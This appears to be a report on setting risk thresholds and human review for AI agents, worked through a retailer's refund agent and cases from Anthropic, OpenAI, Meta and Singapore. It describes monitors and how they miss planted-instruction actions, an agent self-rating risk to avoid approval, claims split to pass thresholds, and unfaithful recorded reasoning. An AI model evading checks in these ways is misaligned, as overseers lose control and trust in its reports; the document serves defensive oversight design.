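Without auto-review, the agent would have interrupted its user 720 times instead of three. The sandbox handles most actions without requiring a judgement about each one. The retailer could get a similar benefit from its limit on which orders and email addresses the agent can use.

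Real work contains too few dangerous actions to measure misses, so Trębacz and colleagues used artificial ones. The reviewing agent denied 90.3 per cent of actions that went beyond the user's wishes, which gives an m of about 0.10. It denied 99.3 per cent of the most serious actions that resulted from planted instructions, but 90.2 per cent when the test also included deletions and data tampering. Many of the additional misses were cases that the researchers also considered minor. The reviewer approved 99.1 per cent of the real requests that users had approved. This figure measures agreement with users rather than accuracy because, as in Anthropic's data, users may have approved some requests they should have refused.

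Trębacz and colleagues warn that auto-review does not guarantee security. It also reviews only actions that leave the sandbox, and 93 per cent of the actions in the sample stayed inside it.

### Risk-scored code review at Meta

Meta uses an adjustable numeric threshold to decide which code changes need a human reviewer. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, called RADAR. Code changes per developer had risen by 51 per cent in a year, mostly because of AI agents, and reviewers could no longer keep up.

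A statistical model gives each change a risk score based on how likely it is to cause a failure in live systems. RADAR ranks the changes by score and considers only the safest for approval without a person. By default, these are the safest 5 per cent of changes written by people and the safest 20 per cent of those from most AI tools. For some AI tasks with a good record, the share can be 50 per cent. To qualify at all, these tasks need 60 days without such a failure, and each has a daily limit of between 10 and 2,000 changes.

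A low risk score alone is not enough for approval. Fixed rules exclude some kinds of code, such as code subject to financial reporting law. An AI reviewer also reads the change and must be at least 8 out of 10 confident that it is safe. A person can still reject changes from AI tools during a set waiting period after approval.

By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and put 331,720 (62 per cent) into use. Engineers reversed RADAR-reviewed changes a third as often as other changes, and the rate of failures in live systems was one-fiftieth that of other changes. RADAR leaves the riskiest changes to people, so these figures do not show that it reviews better than they do.

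Adams and colleagues also report that the typical time to complete a change fell by "over 330%". A time cannot fall by more than 100 per cent, so they probably mean that changes with human review took more than four times as long. The time that changes spent in review fell by 35 per cent.

Meta later raised one limit from the safest 25 per cent of changes to the safest 50 per cent, and the failure rate stayed low. Other parts of the system changed at the same time, so this is weak evidence that the new limit is as safe as the old one.

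### Which systems let a company set a number

| System | What a company can set | Built-in numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's auto mode | Written rules, trusted destinations, actions that always need a person or may never run | Returns to manual approval after 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session |
| OpenAI's auto-review | A written policy for the reviewing agent | Stops after 3 denials in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |
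| Meta's RADAR | The share of changes eligible for automatic approval, for each part of Meta | AI reviewer's confidence of at least 8 out of 10 |

Only RADAR, which Meta built for its own use, has a risk threshold that managers can adjust. That threshold sets a share of changes, so, like an escalation rate, it does not limit losses.

Anthropic and OpenAI offer written rules instead. A company can tell Anthropic's classifier which storage and web addresses to trust, and can block some actions before they reach the classifier. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation explains how to replace part of the reviewer's policy with the company's own text. *Add guardian approval MVP*, a record of a code change, shows that a first version of the reviewer approved actions only if their risk score was below 80. In the current documentation, companies control the reviewer through the written policy. A policy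 that says "be careful with customer data" is as vague as a board statement that says "low appetite".

The retailer can still use such a reviewer if it keeps the numeric threshold in its own gate and measures the reviewer's errors on past refunds. Suppose an automated review costs €0.05, misses 20 per cent of wrong refunds and sends 5 per cent of correct ones to staff, whose reviews cost €4 each. The average cost of reviewing a correct refund is then €0.25, and the threshold for small refunds is about 1 − 0.25/(0.8 × €40) = 0.992. With human reviewers who miss as many errors, the threshold would be 0.875. Automated reviews are cheaper, so many more refunds are worth checking.

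With a threshold of 0.999, the automated reviewer would check 75,000 small refunds a year and pass about 7,500 to staff, who would need about 750 hours to review them instead of 7,500 hours to review all 75,000. If staff caught every error in the refunds passed to them, the loss on small refunds would be €51,600, within the shop's limit of €62,400. If they approved a fifth of those errors, the loss would be €83,280, which is over the limit.

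Who has the final decision matters as much as either reviewer's accuracy. In Anthropic's tester study, a rule requiring both the person and the classifier to block a command would have stopped 137 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13 per cent), while a rule letting either one block it would have stopped 943 (90 per cent). People might look more closely at an action if they knew a classifier had flagged it, but the retailer should test that before it lets staff overrule the automated reviewer with one click. Until then, it could require staff to record new evidence, such as a courier's report, before they release a flagged refund.

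## Running the threshold: monitoring, shared exposure and changes

The European refund agent goes live with a plan for its first year: 147,750 refunds without review, 52,250 reviews and an expected loss of €79,800. The shop based the plan on past requests, one version of a model and the reviewers it had at the time. Any of these can change while the threshold stays the same, so the shop has to keep measuring whether the plan still holds and decide before launch what to do if it doesn't.

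### Key risk indicators

NIST distinguishes leading indicators, which show that a risk is approaching a limit, from lagging indicators, which show that it has passed the limit. In one example, an organisation must fix critical software flaws within 14 days. The leading indicator is the number of important systems with such flaws still unfixed after 10 days, and the lagging indicator is the number after 15 days. Reporting a leading indicator can wait until the regular report, but a lagging indicator needs a separate message.

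A warning has to leave time to act. *Staging Cybersecurity Risks for Enterprise Risk Management and Governance Oversight* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the warning comes at 29 failed logins and the breach at 30. NIST's 2025 revision lowered the warning to 25. It also moved the lagging indicator to 35, although the tolerance was 30, so 32 failed logins in an hour would exceed the tolerance without triggering the indicator.

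The European shop might use these indicators and triggers:

| Indicator | Plan | Warning | Tighter threshold | Suspension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated loss over three months, checked monthly | €20,000 | €30,000 | €40,000 | €100,000 |
| Errors in a random audit of 10 unreviewed refunds a day | 3 a month | 8 a month | 12 a month | 3 in one day |
| Escalation rate, checked weekly | 26% | Below 24% or above 28% | Below 20% | – |
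| Reversed decisions, checked monthly | 46 | 65 | 90 | – |
| Disclosures of customer data | 0 | – | – | 1 |

The loss triggers are far above the planned loss because the loss estimate comes from only about 900 audited refunds each quarter and is typically off by about €9,000. The suspension trigger is 25% of the €400,000 bad-year cap. Three errors in one day's audit would happen by chance only about once in 18 years, so the shop can stop the agent on that evidence alone.

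A rise in the escalation rate overloads the reviewers, but the rate also has a lower limit because a fall may mean that the agent now reports higher confidence in the same refunds. The figure of 46 reversals is based on the assumption that a third of errors are discovered. Most of the discovered errors will be valid claims that the agent refused, since customers rarely report a refund they should not have received.

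IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* adds two indicators for the reviewers: how often they reject or change a proposal, and how quickly they decide. A low rejection rate may mean that the reviewers approve everything or that the agent makes good proposals, so the shop still has to test the reviewers with known errors. *Beyond the Black Box*, a paper by the consultancy IBM Promontory, recommends watching for unusual tool use, such as repeated retries and attempts at unauthorised access. These signals are available within minutes because nobody has to work out whether a refund was right first.

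### What a breach triggers

After a warning, the process owner looks for the cause and includes it in the monthly report. At the next level, the gate switches to a stricter threshold that management approved in advance. For small refunds, the threshold could rise from a score of 0.995 to 0.999. Reviews would then increase from 82 to 205 a day, which adds about 12 hours of work. To avoid overloading the reviewers, the shop should tighten the threshold only for the kind of request that is causing the losses.

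Suspension sends all 548 daily requests to staff, which is 55 hours of work. The planned reviews take about 14 hours, so some 400 requests a day would join the queue. IMDA suggests matching the response to the alert, from a scheduled review to a temporary halt or, in a catastrophe, termination and a fallback. IBM Promontory warns that companies may lose the ability to do the work by hand as people do less of it. The shop can keep that ability by having staff decide some requests from scratch every week.

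The gate can also fail. IBM Promontory recommends blocking an action whenever the system that checks it is unavailable. At the shop, a gate that cannot read the running totals should escalate every refund.

### When every unreviewed refund is wrong

A single fault can make many of an agent's actions wrong. IMDA reports that Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company whose agent answers security questionnaires, found such a fault during development. The agent gave inaccurate answers when its files held several versions of a document, some of them expired. Similarly, a refund agent that read last year's returns policy could repeat the same mistake on every request.

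The table shows the most that the European agent could lose in a day at its planned volume.

| Request | Unreviewed refunds a day | Error cost | Loss if all are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 329 | €40 | €13,150 |
| Medium | 74 | €200 | €14,800 |
| Large | 2 | €2,000 | €4,100 |
| **Total** | **405** | | **€32,050** |

If the fault began on 1 January, losses of about €32,000 a day would pass the €400,000 cap in twelve and a half days. By the middle of the year, routine errors have cost about €40,000, so it would take about eleven days. At the end of December it would take ten, because only €320,000 of the cap is left. The shop should plan for the ten-day case.

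The gate can keep a running total of what the day's unreviewed refunds would cost if all of them were wrong, and stop the agent when the total reaches a daily loss limit, L. If T is the number of days from the start of a fault until someone stops the agent, the shop needs

L × T ≤ €320,000

The limit has to be above €32,000, or it would stop the agent on ordinary days. A limit of €48,000 leaves room for busy days and gives a maximum detection time of 6.7 days. If the shop wants to survive two such faults in one year, each can cost at most €160,000, and the maximum falls to 3.3 days. The shop therefore allows three days to notice the fault, confirm it and stop the agent. Someone has to audit refunds at weekends, since a fault that starts on Friday evening must end by Monday evening.

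The daily limit and the detection time have to change together. If requests double after Christmas, an ordinary day's total reaches €64,000 and the gate would stop the agent every day. A manager who doubles the limit to €96,000 to prevent this also has to cut the detection time to 1.7 days.

If a fault affects every refund, daily audits would reveal it on the first day. If the agent misreads a clause that affects one refund in ten, a day's audit has only a 7 per cent chance of finding at least three errors. But a month of audits would find around 30, well above the trigger of 12, and at about €3,200 a day the fault would take 50 days to cost €160,000.

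An audit interval that suits one agent can be too long for another. Dayos, a Singapore-based automation company, lets an agent close 60 per cent of its internal IT requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. IMDA says a reviewer audits a selection "biweekly", which Dayos accepts because staff can reverse all of these actions. If "biweekly" means every two weeks, the refund agent could lose €449,000 between audits on the same schedule.

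### Why separate budgets fail when agents share a model

Suppose the retailer copies the European agent to two more shops of the same size and gives each agent its own €400,000 cap. An update to the shared model then makes all three agents misread the returns policy. After five days, each shop reports a loss of about €160,000, well within its cap, but the retailer has lost €481,000 in total.

An expected-loss limit doesn't reveal the danger either, because the average loss is the same whether the agents fail separately or together.

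IMDA lists miscoordination, conflict and collusion among the risks of using several agents. Those risks arise when agents interact, but a shared fault can affect agents that never do. The retailer therefore needs a register of the model versions, instructions, policy documents and tools that its agents share. For each item, it adds up the daily loss limits of all the agents that depend on that item. Three agents with limits of €48,000 each could lose €144,000 a day, so the retailer would have little more than a day to detect a shared fault before losses reached €160,000.

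The retailer can't lower each limit much, because an ordinary day already reaches €32,000. It can install updates in one shop a week before the others, so that a faulty update affects only one agent. If it suspends one agent and doesn't know what caused the problem, it should tighten the thresholds of the others on the same model. Using a different model in one shop would also help, but not if all the models are given the same badly worded policy.

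### Limits on totals

A limit on single refunds can fail when a large refund is split into smaller ones. Suppose a customer claims €1,200 for a sofa, and the agent proposes separate refunds of €400 each for the frame, the cushions and the delivery. If each counts as a medium refund, it needs a confidence of 0.987 instead of the 0.9987 required for a large one. At a confidence of 0.99, all three would go through, although the whole claim has an expected loss of at least €12, three times the cost of a review. The agent may split the claim just because the order lists three items.

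The gate should therefore classify each refund by the running total of refunds on the order, as Chen's gate did with coupons for one customer. Totals over 30 days for each customer, payment card and delivery address would catch people who split a claim across orders or accounts, but would also send some loyal customers' valid claims to reviewers.

Agents that draw on one total can overspend it if they check the balance at the same time. If €300 remains and two agents each check for room for a €200 refund at the same moment, both checks pass and the retailer pays €400. To prevent this, the gate has to reserve the amount of each refund before approving it.

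Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, caps the combined bank transfer its payroll agent can make. Before each monthly run, the human resources director sets the ceiling at base salaries plus a margin, and secure hardware blocks anything outside the agent's authority. Ten small wrong payments count towards this ceiling just as one large one does. Errors that total less than the margin can still get through. On a payroll of €1 million, a 5 per cent margin would allow €50,000 of errors.

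### Changes that void a threshold

IMDA recommends deciding in advance which changes trigger a review, including model updates, modified tools, shifts in the business, worse performance and new legal requirements. For the refund agent, the events and tests could be as follows.

| Event | What may no longer hold | What to do before the agent acts alone again |
|---|---|---|
| New model version or new instructions | Confidence scores and error rates | Reset the threshold on labelled cases, then test on new ones |
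| New tool | Action classes, error costs and preventive controls | Classify the tool, price its errors and test cases that use it |
| New customer group or product | Error rate for that group | Escalate its requests until staff have labelled enough of them |
| New returns policy | The right answers in old cases | Relabel the affected cases and repeat the test |
| Higher volume or new costs | Expected loss and number of reviews | Recalculate the thresholds |

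IMDA suggests a lighter review for small changes to an agent's instructions than for a new model. That lighter review may be too lenient for a gate that relies on the agent's scores. The European agent gives a score between 0.99 and 0.995 to about 15,000 small refunds a year, and 7.6 per cent of those refunds are wrong. If new wording raised their scores above 0.995, the gate would stop escalating these refunds and the expected loss would rise by €45,600, even though the agent's decisions were no worse.

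Retesting takes little work if staff recorded the right decision for each old request, not just whether the old model got it right. A program can then grade any new version, and staff have to label new cases only for the final test.

The retailer may not know that a model has changed. IBM Promontory warns that suppliers sometimes update models without notice, and recommends contract terms on updates, compatibility tests and closer monitoring after updates. The retailer can also run the same 100 old requests every morning, without paying out on any of them, and compare the scores with the previous day's. These requests can reveal a change but can't validate a new threshold, because engineers have seen them too often.

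In Singapore, financial firms will have to answer for such changes. In October 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank, issued guidelines that hold them accountable for AI supplied by third parties, as CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports. MAS's 2025 proposal, published by Mondo Visione, lists monitoring and change management among the controls firms need over an AI system's life. The oversight requirements apply from October 2027 and the life-cycle controls from October 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*.

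### Who may loosen a threshold

Anyone on duty should be able to stop the agent, and the gate may tighten a threshold automatically. Loosening a threshold needs approval from more people, because the pressure to loosen it is greatest when reviewers have a long queue.

If the expected loss stays within €80,000, the process owner can propose a looser threshold and the risk function can approve it after checking the test. The chief risk officer and the chief financial officer, who approved the original budget, must approve a larger one. Only the board can relax the ban on disclosing customer data. Engineers make the change in the software, but the gate should accept a looser setting only with a recorded approval.

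### Widening autonomy in stages

GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, introduced AI coding agents in stages. In October 2025 it gave its own developers Windsurf and GitHub Copilot's agent mode. The developers could use them only on non-critical systems that held less data, and could not connect them to other tools through MCP, a common standard for such connections. During this phase, GovTech built central logging and a route to approved tools, and had testers attack the new safeguards.

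The second phase was beginning when IMDA updated its framework in May 2026. This phase extends the agents to developers in other government agencies, then to contractors, and adds approved tools one at a time. GovTech also lets users choose a sandbox where agents run some commands without asking, so people have fewer commands to approve. IMDA's case study includes no error rate that the agents had to meet before the second phase, so it is a better model for limiting exposure than for deciding when to start the next phase.

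The European shop can attach a number to each stage.

| Stage | Refunds paid without review | Loss a day if all are wrong | Evidence needed to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | €0 | A passed test on new cases |
| 2 | A random tenth of small refunds above the threshold | €1,300 | A month without a warning |
| 3 | All small refunds above the threshold | €13,150 | Three months without a tighter threshold |
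| 4 | Medium refunds above the threshold as well | €27,950 | – |

A breach that tightens the threshold also moves the agent back one stage. Reviewers still handle large refunds because the shop would need years of cases to verify the agent's error rate on them.

Microsoft's training course *Define risk-based autonomy and action boundaries* proposes a similar sequence for coding agents. The agent first only proposes changes, then merges low-risk ones after automatic checks, then installs software in a test environment, and finally installs it in the live system if a person approves. The course's sample program decides whether a change needs approval by reading a risk rating in the agent's own plan, so an agent that rated a dangerous change as low-risk would avoid approval. At the shop, the gate should work out the risk from the tool and the amount instead.

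### An auditor's checklist

An auditor can test the whole chain by tracing one number back to the board. For example, the gate lets a small refund proceed if the agent's score is at least 0.995, which corresponded to the calculated confidence threshold of 0.933 in the shop's labelled cases.

| Link | Number | Evidence to expect | Sign of convenience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | 0.995 | Live setting and a log of changes, with names and dates | The setting is older than the model, or changed during a backlog |
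| Test | 104 errors in 8,000 accepted refunds | Labelled cases, a separate final test and results of failed versions | Only the successful test survives |
| Formula | 0.933 | The calculation, with λ = 0.5 | The calculation is dated after the threshold |
| Costs | €40 per error, €4 per review | Past cases and the experts' range of €20 to €80 | Every estimate is at the end of its range that saves reviews |
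| Loss budget | €80,000 a year | Signed approval and the division of the €200,000 for customer service | The budget equals the loss the agent was already making |
| Board | "Low appetite" | The approved statement and minutes | Nobody showed the board a figure in euros |

The auditor should then work backwards from the gate's settings to check that they still give an expected loss of €79,800.

Suppose the auditor finds the gate set to 0.99 instead of 0.995. That setting halves the reviews of small refunds and saves €60,000 a year, while losses rise by €45,600. The manager's accounts improve by €14,400, but losses on small refunds alone are now €108,000, more than the budget for all refunds. This change needed a decision by the chief risk officer and the chief financial officer, so the auditor should ask to see their approval.

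The auditor also needs to replay some individual refunds to check that the gate applies the correct setting. IBM Promontory recommends keeping a tamper-proof log of the original request, the agent's plan, every tool call and its result, and the confidence score. MAS and a group of financial firms propose checkpoints that verify and record each action before it runs, according to Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026). The auditor can use such records to check the score, the threshold in force and the running total at the time of payment.

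IBM Promontory also wants auditors to examine the agent's recorded reasoning, but IMDA cautions that this reasoning may not faithfully explain what the agent did. The auditor should therefore give more weight to the tool calls and the gate's records, and check that every escalated refund has a reviewer's decision dated before the payment.
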